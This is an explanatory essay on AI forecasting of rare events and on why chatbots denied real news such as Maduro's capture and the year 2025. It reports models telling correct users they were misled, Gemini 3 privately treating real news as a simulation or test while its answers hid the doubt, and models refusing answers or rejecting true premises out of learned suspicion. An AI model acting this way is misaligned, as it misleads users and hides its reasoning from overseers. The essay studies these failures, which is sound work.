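Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, but that nobody yet knows how far this carries over to other kinds. As of October 2025, the best language model on ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, still trailed superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) by 0.02 in Brier score, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. In July 2026 the institute announced that the gap had probably closed (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*).

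Metaculus compares teams of bots and professionals in a series called FutureEval. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). A year earlier the professionals had led by 20 points.

We can learn very little from overall results like these about events with a 1 per cent chance. *FutureEval Spring Results* compares professionals with bots on 99 questions from the spring round. Even if every question had been about an event with a 1 per cent chance, there would have been a 37 per cent chance that none of the events happened. The superforecasters' record on ForecastBench is even smaller. Of the questions from forecasting sites that they answered in July 2024, only 57 had been resolved by August 2026.

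*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examines a further complication in ForecastBench. On market questions, the benchmark shows forecasters the market price or crowd forecast from ten days before their own forecasts are due. About half of these questions have a price within 5 percentage points of 0 or 100 per cent, so repeating the price is a strong strategy. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they were shown, and none beat it after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Compared with the market, the average forecaster did best where the price was least certain and worst where it was close to 0 or 100 per cent. One model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices, so if it is well calibrated on long shots, that is only because the market is.

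Metaculus' *FutureEval* reports that most winning bots adjust their forecasts for calibration afterwards and cap them at a minimum and a maximum, so they never forecast zero. Under the logarithmic score, a bot that can't go below 1 per cent loses only about 0.009 nats on average when the true risk is 1 in 10,000, whereas a forecast of zero would bring an infinite penalty if the event happened. But a bot with that floor can't help anybody who needs to tell a risk of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 10,000. A bot can win a tournament without being able to do this, so we can't infer from its rank how well it would judge the prior for a very surprising report.

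### Where betting on no change does well

The rule does best on questions about whether something that rarely changes will change soon, particularly when exciting news carries little information. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* describes how superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts about the US Federal Reserve in response to prominent news that contained no signal from the Fed itself, and they were right. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the example, but the reasoning is sound because news that would have appeared whatever the Fed intended has a likelihood ratio near 1.

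The rule also looks good when compared with expert pundits. *Against "Nothing Ever Happens"* describes the psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of 82,000 predictions by 284 experts, who barely beat chance and did worse than simple models that extended recent trends. It also cites the sociologist Peter Rossi, who spent decades evaluating social programmes and concluded that the expected net effect of any large one is about zero. Despite his objections, Mowshowitz thinks the best forecasters should keep the rock on their desks as a reminder not to get carried away.

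A trader can profit by betting against improbable events without believing that their chance is zero. Suppose that a market prices 100 possible wars and coups at 5 cents each, and the true chance of each is 3 per cent. Betting against all of them costs $95 and returns $97 on average, even though the trader expects about three of them to happen. If six happen, the trader loses a dollar, but one who had borrowed heavily in the belief that none would happen could be ruined.

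The rule of always predicting that nothing will happen is meant for forecasts, and it stops being a good guide once reports arrive. If three independent newspapers have reported a prime minister's resignation, the long record of days without one doesn't justify still saying "no", because the original forecast already took those days into account.

The rule fails worst when forecasters use it instead of looking at the evidence. On 31 January 2020 the news site Vox asked on Twitter whether the new coronavirus would be a deadly pandemic, and answered "No." *Against "Nothing Ever Happens"* accepts the rule as a reasonable default on most days, but argues that it fails when an event has no close precedent. Covid is a slightly awkward example, since there had been pandemics before. The bigger problem was that people were reassured by the small number of cases even though the number was growing.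 Tetlock's simple models extended trends, and a forecaster who had done the same in February 2020 would have expected many more cases.

Some people who saw the danger kept quiet about it. Kelsey Piper, a Vox reporter, wrote in early February that it was too soon to reassure anyone, and privately told her family to plan for quarantine. She later said she had held back in print because she didn't want to sound alarmist or get ahead of health officials. Reporters have a reason to hold back, because a false warning embarrasses them immediately, while the harm from a missing warning comes later and is shared by everybody.

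Mowshowitz suggests that the queen could have avoided the same problem by working out how often alarms should go off and becoming suspicious if years passed without one. She could also have had someone put strange-smelling material beside the volcano now and then, to see who reported it. A volcanologist who notices nine signs in ten would miss three of these tests in a row only once in 1,000 times, so the queen could have caught the advisers with rocks within weeks, instead of waiting about 3,000 years for three real eruptions.

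## Why do language models deny events that have happened?

Some language models have denied events that newspapers had already reported. This is similar to always predicting that nothing will happen, but applied to the past.

A language model learns to produce text from a large collection of documents. Its *training cutoff* is the date after which the collection contains little or no information. Its *stored knowledge* is what it can state from training alone. Information about later events can reach it only through its *context*, the text it reads when it answers, which includes the user's message and sometimes web search results.

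### The Maduro answers

American forces reached Nicolás Maduro's compound at 1:01 a.m. Eastern time on 3 January 2026 and were back over the sea by 3:29, according to Fortune (2026). Garcia Cano and Toropin (2026) of the Associated Press had reported his capture online by 8:35. A little before 9, the magazine WIRED asked several chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. It used the free default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which most people use, and Perplexity, a search service that advertises real-time answers.

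Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes the two worst replies. ChatGPT flatly denied the event, attributed the question to "a mix-up with real events", stated that Maduro was still in power, and blamed sensational headlines and social media misinformation. Perplexity replied that no "credible reporting or official records" supported the question's premise, and that any sensational claims probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* notes that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake.

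Not knowing about the raid was a small fault. As one Slashdot reader commented, nobody would have complained if the chatbots had said they didn't know about recent events. It was worse that they told users who were right that they were mistaken, and explained how the supposed mistake had come about. Columbia University's Tow Center, writing in the Columbia Journalism Review, worries that such answers could persuade people that someone has manipulated them.

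The question was itself evidence of the capture. Suppose 1 user in 100 would ask it on the morning after such a raid, and 1 in a million would ask it on an ordinary day as a joke, a test or a misunderstanding. The question then has a likelihood ratio of 10,000, which raises even a prior probability of 1 in 10,000 to about 50 per cent. These figures are invented, but people seldom ask why a particular president has just been captured when he hasn't. At anything like those odds, a search that takes a few seconds is worth doing.

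### Gemini and the year 2025

Seven weeks earlier, Google's Gemini 3 had denied that the year was 2025, a far less surprising fact than a raid. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, was trying the model the day before its release on 18 November 2025, according to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025). Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model's training data ran only through 2024.

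*Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* reproduces Karpathy's account. He gave the model articles and images from 2025, and it said they were all fake and accused him of making them with generative AI. It cited small details in thumbnails and Wikipedia entries as "dead giveaways". Karpathy then noticed that he had left the search tool off. With search on, the model found current pages and agreed that he was right. He thought he might also have had an early version with an out-of-date *system prompt*, the instructions that a company or app places before the user's first message.

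The model was right that anyone can fake an article, but the claim that the present was later than its training cutoff needed very little evidence. A company can't release a model until it has collected the training data, and people then use the model for months or years, so the claim is practically certain before anyone shows the model anything. Gemini treated this near-certainty as wildly improbable, and then took the improbability as a sign that the documents were forgeries. Saint-Amans made the same mistake when he took a mayor's signed statement about falling stones as proof that country people were credulous.

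Turning on search did not always help. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, Alice Blair describes asking Gemini 3 to edit a newsletter about recent AI news. In the reasoning it wrote before answering, which users see in lightly summarised form, Gemini concluded that it had to treat the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario", partly because its system prompt gave the date as 18 November 2025, which it took to be in the future. It also took GPT-5, which OpenAI had already released, to be imaginary. None of this was apparent from the edits it returned.

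Users were still seeing this in February 2026. When one of them asked Gemini 3 Pro who led the US Department of War, the model first suggested in its reasoning that the search results, which were dated 2026 and mentioned JD Vance as vice-president, came from satire or an alternate reality. It then correctly named Pete Hegseth. In its reasoning on another question, it called real news stories "almost certainly simulated" and proposed to answer as if they were true. The final answers were usually right, so someone who read only those would not have noticed the model's doubts.

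ChatGPT falsely denied the event without consulting the news, whereas Gemini often had the news in its context, repeated it accurately, and described it as fiction in its reasoning. The two failures may have different causes.

### Old data and no sense of time

According to the Tow Center, the ChatGPT version that WIRED tested had a training cutoff of September 2024, 15 months before the raid. The cutoff explains why the model had no stored knowledge of the raid, but not why its answer included the claim that Maduro was still in power. If a president has a 1 per cent chance of losing power each month, he has a 14 per cent chance of losing it within 15 months (1 − 0.99^15). The model's stored knowledge supported only the statement that Maduro was president in September 2024.

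A model has to use the right date to allow for the gap. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) found that models have two separate notions of the current year, and that changing one doesn't change the other.

They measured the first notion through grammar, by giving a model an opening such as "In 1960 there" and comparing the probability of a past-tense continuation ("was", "were") with that of a present or future one ("is", "are", "will"). The first year for which the past tense is less likely than the other forms counts as the present in the model's grammar. In 13 models that had completed only the first stage of training, on raw documents, this year was on average within 0.85 years of the training cutoff.

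The researchers measured the second notion by asking for the current year. The answer depends heavily on *fine-tuning*, a later stage in which developers train the model to imitate example responses to prompts. Before fine-tuning, a small open model called OLMo2-1B gave very different years for different versions of the question, with an average of 2011, although its training data ran to the end of 2023. After fine-tuning, it answered 2023 every time. When the researchers added 200 to every year in the fine-tuning examples, it answered 2223.

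A system prompt easily changes the year a model states, but the model's grammar often doesn't change to match. The researchers fine-tuned a version of OLMo2-1B with the year in its system prompt, then told it the current year was each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. It stated the given year 94.6 per cent of the time. Its grammar matched that year only 1.7 per cent of the time, and the year its grammar implied was always between 2019 and 2030. Qwen3.5-27B, a newer and larger model, did best on the grammar test, but although it always stated the right year, its grammar matched only 53.3 per cent of the time.

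This could explain how Gemini 3, even with the correct date in its system prompt, could still write about that date as the future. But van Adrichem and colleagues didn't test Gemini 3, and they measured verb tenses, not disbelief, so the connection is conjecture.

The date in a prompt can affect a model's answers to questions that have nothing to do with time. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) gave six open models questions from four standard tests and changed only the date in the system prompt. When one ordinary date from 2024 to 2026 was replaced with another, a median of 6.6 per cent of answers switched between right and wrong. The switches mostly cancelled out, so the median change in the overall score was only 2.3 percentage points. Moving the date by one day switched 4.3 per cent of answers, about as many as changing the number of questions processed at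 once. Most of this effect looks like a general sensitivity to small changes in the prompt.

Two Llama models, from Meta, did sometimes react to the date itself. Their system prompts state a knowledge cutoff of December 2023 just above the current date. Zahran and colleagues searched for the most disruptive dates. One in the year 3846 lowered the larger model's score on a test of academic knowledge by 36.5 points. The models often refused to answer and questioned the date instead. When the smaller model was given dates of this kind, refusals made up 61 per cent of the answers that went from right to wrong on two of the tests.

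An old cutoff and a newer date in the prompt are not enough to produce these refusals. Most of the dates that reduced accuracy were long before the cutoff, in years such as 1342 and 1963, and their effect depended on the exact day and month. No date from 2024 to 2026 caused a statistically significant loss of accuracy in any of the six models, even though the other four also had a cutoff in their system prompts.

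### Failing to search

The Tow Center attributes ChatGPT's denial to a failure to search the web. When the Center asked WIRED's question again on 5 January, ChatGPT searched and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so if the training cutoff alone had caused the denial, the second answer should have been out of date too.

Searching costs money and slows the answer down, so chatbots don't do it for every question. An automatic system decides when to search, and companies don't disclose how it works. Perplexity's spokesman told WIRED that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". The Tow Center takes this to mean that Perplexity used fewer computing resources on the question, and so may have answered it from stale data.

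Marcus explains ChatGPT's recovery differently. It no longer made the mistake when he tried it a couple of hours after the first reports, and he inferred that OpenAI had patched this particular problem by hand. Slashdot readers also got correct answers that Saturday afternoon, with links to news stories. The links and the Tow Center's test both suggest that the correct answers came from search, and Marcus gives no direct evidence of a patch, so the Tow Center's explanation is better supported.

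Differences between Google's products support the same conclusion. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user found that the model gave the right date in the web app but kept giving the date as May 2024 in AI Studio, a site for developers. Another user replied that the web app comes with tools such as search. *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future* describes using Gemini in 2026 inside a coding program to convert a website to another format. Gemini offered to add some references and made up the links, while the web app supplied real, current ones when asked.

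If a system searches only when stored knowledge seems insufficient, surprising news may be the least likely to trigger a search. A question about next week's weather obviously needs fresh information, but a question about the capture of a president can seem already answered because the model's training data contain no such event. This would be another form of the rarity error, since the system would fail to look for evidence of the event because it was improbable. This explanation fits the Tow Center's suggestion that a model can wrongly treat its training data as sufficient, but it is only a conjecture without details of how the companies decide when to search.

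Searching would not have guaranteed a good answer either, because some web summaries of WIRED's article repeated the chatbots' mistake. *AI Chatbots and Real-Time News* (2026) calls the capture a "Fictional Crisis", and The AI Report's *AI Chatbots Show Mixed Accuracy on Breaking News Events* says WIRED tested the chatbots with "a fabricated scenario". Neither page is evidence about the raid, because both summarise an article that treated it as real. But a chatbot that counted pages without tracing them to their source might treat these as two reports that the raid never happened.

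Failure to search doesn't fully explain these denials. Without searching, ChatGPT could still have said that it didn't know, but it said that the user was mistaken. Gemini 3 searched and found news stories, then called them fictional.

### Learned suspicion of false premises

Developers teach models to reject questions with false premises. A model asked when James Watt invented the aeroplane should say that he didn't, instead of making up a date. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) shows that this training can also lead models to reject questions whose premises are true.

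Researchers studied Tülu 3, an open model whose makers have published all its fine-tuning data. About 11,000 of the examples teach it to push back against users, and about 250 of those reject false claims about inventions in questions like "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" The finished model also rejected true claims in questions of the same form. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that he hadn't invented it.

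To check that the examples were the cause, Murray and colleagues trained several models on different numbers of them. Training on more examples of rejected false inventions made the models reject more real ones. Removing those examples, or adding questions about real inventions with proper answers, reduced the wrongful rejections. In every case, the models still rejected more than 90 per cent of the false inventions.

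The model had learned its base rate from a badly selected sample. In those 250 examples, every question about when somebody invented something had a false premise, but most people who ask such a question outside the training data are asking about a real invention. A model that takes its base rate from the examples will therefore greatly overestimate how often such questions have a false premise.

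Larger commercial models sometimes make similar mistakes. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. Murray and colleagues also built a program that automatically searches for prompts that provoke a chosen fault. They used it to search for prompts that make a model contradict the user without justification. Of the 75 prompts it selected for Haiku 4.5, 52 per cent had this effect. The figure was 23 per cent for GPT-5.1, 12 per cent for Gemini 3 and 9 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. The program was searching for the worst cases it could find, so these figures are not error rates for ordinary use.

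Like the invention questions, WIRED's question took an event for granted and asked why it had happened. ChatGPT's reply also had the form of a lesson in correcting false premises, including an account of how the confusion might have arisen. The resemblance is suggestive, but nobody outside OpenAI can trace the reply to particular training examples, so for ChatGPT this explanation is still a conjecture.

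A related guess is that models deny odd news because they have been trained to resist *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document in the hope that a model will follow them. This training could make a model suspicious of anything odd in its context. Murray and colleagues found one answer that sounds like excessive caution from such training. Asked whether it remembered Article 33 of China's veterans' law, a model replied, "No, that's a fabricated jailbreak attempt" (a jailbreak is a prompt meant to get round a model's safety rules). One reply doesn't establish that this training causes models to deny the news.

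### The Google DeepMind experiment

The most direct evidence about Gemini comes from Google's own researchers. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, an informal report from its interpretability team in June 2026, tried to find out which part of training makes the model doubt the date. (SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning.)

The team wrote 800 prompts that asked a model to summarise documents dated 2026. Another model then read each response and its reasoning, and the score was the percentage that expressed doubt that the year was really 2026. Gemini 3 Flash expressed this doubt after Google's usual fine-tuning, but Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, did not after its own usual fine-tuning.

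The two models differ in too many ways for that comparison to identify the cause. The team therefore took the version of Gemini 3 Flash that had not been fine-tuned and trained several copies of it, varying only the responses. All the copies used the same 10,000 prompts, drawn at random from Olmo's fine-tuning data. One copy learned from the original responses in that data, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The other copies learned from new responses by Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1.

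The copy that imitated Gemini 3.1 Pro doubted the date, but the copy that imitated Olmo's original responses did not. With Kimi and GLM also included as teachers, the copies' scores tended to follow their teachers', though on this measure the teachers always doubted the date more than their copies did. All the copies had the same stored knowledge from the first stage of training and the same cutoff, so an old cutoff alone can't explain Gemini's disbelief.

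The team then looked for the responses that carried the fault. When they mixed Gemini's and Olmo's responses at random, disbelief rose smoothly with Gemini's share. But some prompts mattered much more than others. For 734 of the 10,000, at least one of the two responses mentioned a date. The team swapped or removed the responses to just these prompts:

| Responses to the 734 date prompts | Responses to the other 9,266 prompts | Does the copy doubt the date? |
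|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Gemini's | Yes |
| Olmo's | Olmo's | No |
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Yes |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | No |
| None (prompts removed) | Gemini's | Yes, almost as much as before |

The third row shows that Gemini's responses to about 7 per cent of the prompts were enough to pass on the fault. The fourth shows that replacing those responses was enough to prevent it. The last row shows that deleting them instead hardly helped.

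Besides leaving out a bad example, Olmo's responses evidently showed the model how to handle a date normally. When the prompts were removed, the model no longer had that guidance, and it learned behaviour similar to the bad example from the rest of Gemini's responses. Google DeepMind doesn't know how. Those responses may contain milder doubts that are hard to detect, or the model may pick up a general character from them and behave as that character would. Filtering can work, since Murray and colleagues found that deleting examples reduced the wrongful rejection of inventions. This is possibly because they removed a small, uniform set of examples, whereas signs of disbelief appear in much of what Gemini writes.

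The experiment used one model as the student and a set of prompts from outside Google, and the team presents it as preliminary. It also doesn't explain how Gemini 3.1 Pro itself came to doubt the date. But it is the only evidence here that comes from changing one part of Gemini's training and observing whether the disbelief appears or disappears.

### Suspicion of being tested

Gemini's reasoning often mentions tests and simulations, which suggests that it may deny real events because it thinks it is being tested. Companies test their models on invented scenarios, and a model that mistook every conversation for such a test would have no reason to believe the news in it. Blair reported that Gemini 3 often put the chance that it was in a simulated environment above 99 per cent. During an ordinary coding task, its estimates of the chance that it was in an evaluation ranged from 10 to 65 per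 cent. She speculated that Google had trained it too heavily on evaluations, using *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for good results.

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compared finished Gemini models with versions that had been fine-tuned but had not gone through reinforcement learning. The two kinds scored about the same on a range of safety tests, including one of how often the model recognised that it was being evaluated. A model therefore does not need to go through reinforcement learning itself to suspect that it is being tested, though reinforcement learning could still have shaped an earlier model whose responses later models imitated.

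The swapping experiment tested the link with disbelief more directly. Gemini or Olmo mentioned that it might be in a simulation when responding to 2,327 of the 10,000 prompts. Swapping or removing these responses changed the model's disbelief about the date by no more than their share of the data would predict. The 734 date prompts had a far larger effect, although there were a third as many of them. So the disbelief doesn't seem to come from imitating talk of simulations. In a particular conversation, though, a suspicion of being tested could still lead the model to dismiss a news story.

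Conversely, a mistaken belief about the date could cause the suspicion of being tested. Suppose a model first gives an 89 per cent chance that it is 2024, a 10 per cent chance that it is in a test that simulates 2025, and a 1 per cent chance that it really is 2025. It then searches and finds news dated November 2025. The news rules out the first possibility and fits the other two equally well, so the chance of a test rises to 10/11, or 91 per cent. The chance that it really is 2025 also rises, but only to 9 per cent.

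| | Before the search | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| It is 2024 | 89% | 0% |
| It is a test that pretends to be 2025 | 10% | 91% |
| It really is 2025 | 1% | 9% |

Blair saw something like this in Gemini 3, which would often search to find out whether it was in a simulation and become more convinced that it was. The arithmetic resembles that of Henry's celebrity stories, where each new report made it more likely that he was a liar. More news can't fix this, because a test could contain any amount of it. If the model had instead started with a 1 per cent chance of 2024, a 10 per cent chance of a test and an 89 per cent chance of 2025, the same search would have left it about 90 per cent sure that the news was real. On this account, the mistake is in the model's prior for the date. But the figures are invented, and no experiment has shown that Gemini's suspicion arises this way.

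### Do newer models still do it?

Smaller Google models and other companies' models also had this fault, and it persisted beyond the winter of 2025–26. A reader who commented on the Google DeepMind experiment had run a quick test on three open models and found that Google's Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 sometimes rejected the date, but not much more often than Alibaba's Qwen3.5. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (2026), published in April on the blog In That Howling Infinite, contains a long conversation in which ChatGPT still argued that Maduro's capture could not have happened. One user's conversation is weak evidence of how often this occurs, but it shows that the problem had not entirely gone away three months after the raid.

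It is unclear whether models released since the summer of 2026 still deny recent events, and earlier tests can't simply be reused to find out. A document dated January 2026 is a good test for a model whose training data stop in 2024, but a model trained on data from 2026 could pass because it already has information about the events, without having learned anything about the passage of time. A fair test needs documents from after each model's training cutoff. It should record the model's reasoning as well as its answer, and include some false stories so that a model can't pass by accepting every story.

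## How do language models weigh what they read against what they remember?

When a language model reads a report of a surprising event, its answer can draw on both the report and its stored knowledge of what usually happens. Stored knowledge should make an unlikely event harder to establish without ruling it out, so the model has to distinguish unlikely events from impossible ones.

### Unlikely or impossible?

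*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) tested 35 *base models*, which have been through only the first stage of training and continue whatever text they are given. Each test compared two sentences that differed by one word. One described something possible, and the other something impossible, because it gave an object a role that only a living thing can play. A model passed if it gave the possible sentence the higher probability.

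For example, "The cure for the disease was discovered by the…" could end with "doctor", which is typical, or "guest", which is odd but possible. The endings "stamp" and "medication" are both impossible, though "medication" suits the topic. The table gives the share of English pairs that two models got right, where guessing would score 50 per cent. Both models belong to Pythia, a family of open models in many sizes.

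| Possible ending | Impossible ending | 14 million parameters | 6.9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical (doctor) | Off topic (stamp) | 76% | 99% |
| Typical (doctor) | On topic (medication) | 61% | 93% |
| Odd (guest) | Off topic (stamp) | 56% | 75% |
| Odd (guest) | On topic (medication) | 30% | 28% |

A model nearly 500 times larger did much better on the first three comparisons but no better on the last. All 35 models in the main experiment also scored at or below chance on that comparison. They tended to rank sentences like "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake" above ones like "the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer", apparently because brakes have more to do with cars than explorers do.

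This is weaker evidence of confusion than it looks, because the probability of a sentence measures how likely someone is to write those words, and hardly anyone writes about either explorers or brakes issuing parking tickets. Michaelov and colleagues also found that models favoured sentences with common words, and they tested only one kind of impossibility. Their results still show that a base model's sentence probabilities would make a poor prior for a strange event.

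The distinction may still exist inside the model. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for it in the numbers a model computes as it reads a sentence. They used four categories, which they illustrate with chilling a drink using ice (probable), snow (improbable), fire (impossible) and yesterday (inconceivable). For each pair of categories, they took matched sentences, subtracted the model's internal numbers for one from those for the other, and averaged the differences to get a direction. To classify a new pair of sentences, they checked which one lay further along that direction.

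In models with at least 2 billion parameters, this method matched or beat sentence probability for every pair of categories testable on new data. It also beat sentence probability on hard pairs from the collection that supplied Michaelov and colleagues' English sentences. Sentences that people disagreed about tended to fall between the categories. As models grew and trained, they learned to distinguish improbable from impossible last, a distinction young children also find difficult.

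Neither study tested the answers a current assistant gives after fine-tuning and, often, written reasoning. If asked directly, such an assistant would almost certainly say that a brake can't issue a parking ticket. Confusion about what is possible also doesn't explain why ChatGPT denied the capture of Nicolás Maduro, since a president can plainly be captured. It is harder to say how much weight a model gives to a report that contradicts its stored knowledge.

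### Setting a passage against stored knowledge

Researchers study this by asking a model a question without a passage, to find out what answer it has stored, and then asking again with a passage that supports a different answer. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, trace this approach to a 2021 study that replaced the names in passages with other names. They also describe ClashEval, a 2024 test built largely from documents with altered facts, in which models followed a document more readily when they were less sure of their own answer. Bayes' rule implies that they should, because a weakly held belief takes less evidence to overturn.

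Older models departed from the rule in other ways. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o to state their confidence with and without various kinds of evidence. Sound evidence raised their confidence, as it should. On science questions, irrelevant passages lowered GPT-3.5's average confidence from 85 to 71 per cent and its accuracy from 67 to 53 per cent, though they should have changed neither.

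#### Plausible and implausible contradictions

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) varied how believable the passages that contradicted a model's stored answer were. For example, if the stored answer is that a boulder thrown up by an asteroid impact made the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, a plausible contradiction is that Mars's gravity made them, and an implausible one is that they come from a dance party.

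The researchers sometimes told models to ignore the passage and answer from their own knowledge. In a version of the study that added GPT-5.2, it scored 89.2 per cent when the passage agreed with its stored answer, 71.8 per cent when the passage contradicted that answer implausibly, and 33.7 per cent when the contradiction was plausible. GPT-5.2 was much better at ignoring implausible claims than plausible ones. This is useful when the implausible claim is false, but a true report of a very surprising event may sound implausible too.

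The score of 33.7 per cent shows that GPT-5.2 often failed to follow the instruction, but it does not show that the model was gullible. The plausible contradictions came from collections of questions with more than one acceptable answer, so the passage could well have been right.

When Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the opposite instruction, to answer only from the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with passages that matched its prior knowledge. This result is more worrying, because somebody who asks for a summary of astonishing news needs the model to report what the text says, whether or not it is true.

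Repeating a passage several times also made models better at answering from it, about as much as adding an explanation did, even though repetition adds no evidence.

#### How the user puts it

A contradiction can also come from the user, and its wording matters. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) took 3,462 facts, replaced each with a falsehood such as "London is the capital of France", and expressed each falsehood in 19 ways. They then asked 18 open models, with 1 to 30 billion parameters, whether the original fact was true and whether the falsehood was true. A model counted as persuaded only if it rejected the fact and accepted the falsehood.

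The most persuasive wordings included commands ("Remember that London is the capital of France"), formal language, appeals to authority, and the tone people use with small children. The least persuasive included "might be", "my brother believes" and counterfactual statements. Larger models were generally harder to persuade, and instruction-tuned models were harder to persuade than base models.

Citing a reference book should carry more weight than citing somebody's brother, because the book is less likely to be wrong about a capital city. But giving the model a command or talking to it like a toddler adds no evidence. Every statement in the test was false, so we also can't tell from the results whether the models that resisted would have accepted a true correction.

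### Why no fixed rule works

Many methods for handling conflicts between the context and a model's stored knowledge have a built-in preference. Some follow the context, some amplify its influence, and others start from the stored knowledge. Pham Van and Tran argue that any such preference will fail in some settings, because the right choice depends on how often the context is right in the setting where people use the model.

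Suppose the context and stored knowledge give different answers. Let C mean that the context's answer is right, M that the stored answer is right, and E whatever evidence is available about the two. Bayes' rule in odds form then compares the sources with each other:

P(C given E) / P(M given E) = P(C) / P(M) × P(E given C) / P(E given M)

The first fraction on the right is the prior, which depends on the setting. The second is a likelihood ratio. Both answers can be wrong, so the more probable of the two can still be improbable.

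How much a model should trust its stored answer over the context depends on the source, as an example with invented figures shows. A model gives the same stored answer six times out of six, and it does this three times as often when the stored answer is right as when the context is. If the context comes from a news agency that is right in 80 per cent of such conflicts, while stored knowledge is right in 10 per cent, the odds favour the agency by 8 to 1 before the model's consistency is counted and by 8 to 3 afterwards. If the context comes from a gossip forum that is right in 20 per cent of conflicts, while stored knowledge is right in 60 per cent, the odds against the forum rise from 3 to 1 to 9 to 1. The model should therefore follow the agency and distrust the forum, even if both make the same claim.

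#### Straight lines under a curve

Pham Van and Tran score a correct answer as 1, a wrong one as −1 and a refusal to answer as 0. An answer with probability q of being right scores 2q − 1 on average, so a model should answer only when q is above one half.

Now let π be the share of contexts that are right. A rule that takes no account of π has one average score on right contexts and another on wrong ones, so its overall score is:

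S(π) = π × (score on right contexts) + (1 − π) × (score on wrong contexts)

This is a straight line on a graph of S against π. It assumes that settings differ only in how often the context is right, not in what right and wrong contexts look like.

Pham Van and Tran built a benchmark called GRACE to measure how models weigh context against stored knowledge. Each question comes with a small set of linked facts from Wikidata, an open database, in four versions. One version contains the facts that lead to the right answer, one leaves out a necessary fact, one replaces the right facts with wrong ones, and one includes both the right and the wrong facts. The question and the model's stored knowledge stay the same, so any change in the score must come from the context. The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

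They tested thirteen existing methods. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, methods that followed the context or left the choice to the model scored between 64 and 72 when the context was right and between −57 and −74 when it was wrong. Astute RAG, which relies more on stored knowledge, scored 40 when the context was right and −8 when it was wrong. Qwen's unaided answers were wrong slightly more often than right, so ignoring the context altogether would not have solved the problem.

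The table compares Astute RAG with a context-following method that scores 70 and −66, which is within the reported ranges:

| Share of contexts that are right | Follows the context | Astute RAG | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −66 | −8 | −8 |
| 25% | −32 | 4 | 4 |
| 50% | 2 | 16 | 16 |
| 75% | 36 | 28 | 36 |
| 100% | 70 | 40 | 70 |

Each method's score rises by a constant amount at every step, but the last column rises by 12, 12, 20 and 34. Someone who knew what share of contexts were right could use Astute RAG until that share reached about two-thirds, and then switch. With more rules to choose from, the best available score changes slope more often and forms a convex curve, which gets steeper from left to right. No fixed rule can score above this curve, and a rule that is best in one setting scores below it wherever another rule would do better.

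#### What the size of a disagreement can't show

A method called AdaCAD compares a model's probabilities for the next word with and without the context. The more the two sets of probabilities differ, the more it amplifies the context's influence.

The measure of difference is symmetrical. If one clock shows three and another shows seven, at least one is wrong, but the four-hour gap doesn't indicate which. Pham Van and Tran prove that if the size of the gap is unrelated to which source is right, no rule that uses it can beat the best rule that ignores it.

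In a test with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, AdaCAD's measure averaged 0.375 on wrong contexts when the model's own answer was right and 0.367 when it wasn't, a difference that chance could easily explain. The measure was somewhat higher for wrong contexts than for right ones, so it did help detect wrong contexts.

With Llama, AdaCAD scored higher than any other method when the context was right. But when the context was wrong and the model could have answered correctly without it, AdaCAD gave a wrong answer 69.7 per cent of the time, compared with 19.9 per cent for the same model reading the context normally. Both gave the right answer only 11 to 13 per cent of the time, so amplifying the context mostly turned refusals to answer into mistakes.

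Good evidence that an event is rare is a better reason to doubt a report of it than a large gap between the report and a model's expectations, because the gap is also large when the expectations are wrong.

#### Giving the model a prior

Before answering, the model in Pham Van and Tran's own system writes short notes on what it knows about the facts in the context. It does this six times, because a model tends to repeat what it knows and vary what it guesses. A small trained network estimates how likely each note is to be true. The model then states what the context supports and what its own knowledge supports, and a second small program estimates the probability that each candidate answer is right.

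The user supplies the prior, which is the share of contexts they expect to be right. The program learned from data in which a quarter of contexts were right, or odds of 1 to 3. If the user says three-quarters are right, the odds are 3 to 1, so the program multiplies the odds of any answer taken from the context by nine. An answer with a 30 per cent chance of being right then has a 79 per cent chance, and the program gives it instead of staying silent.

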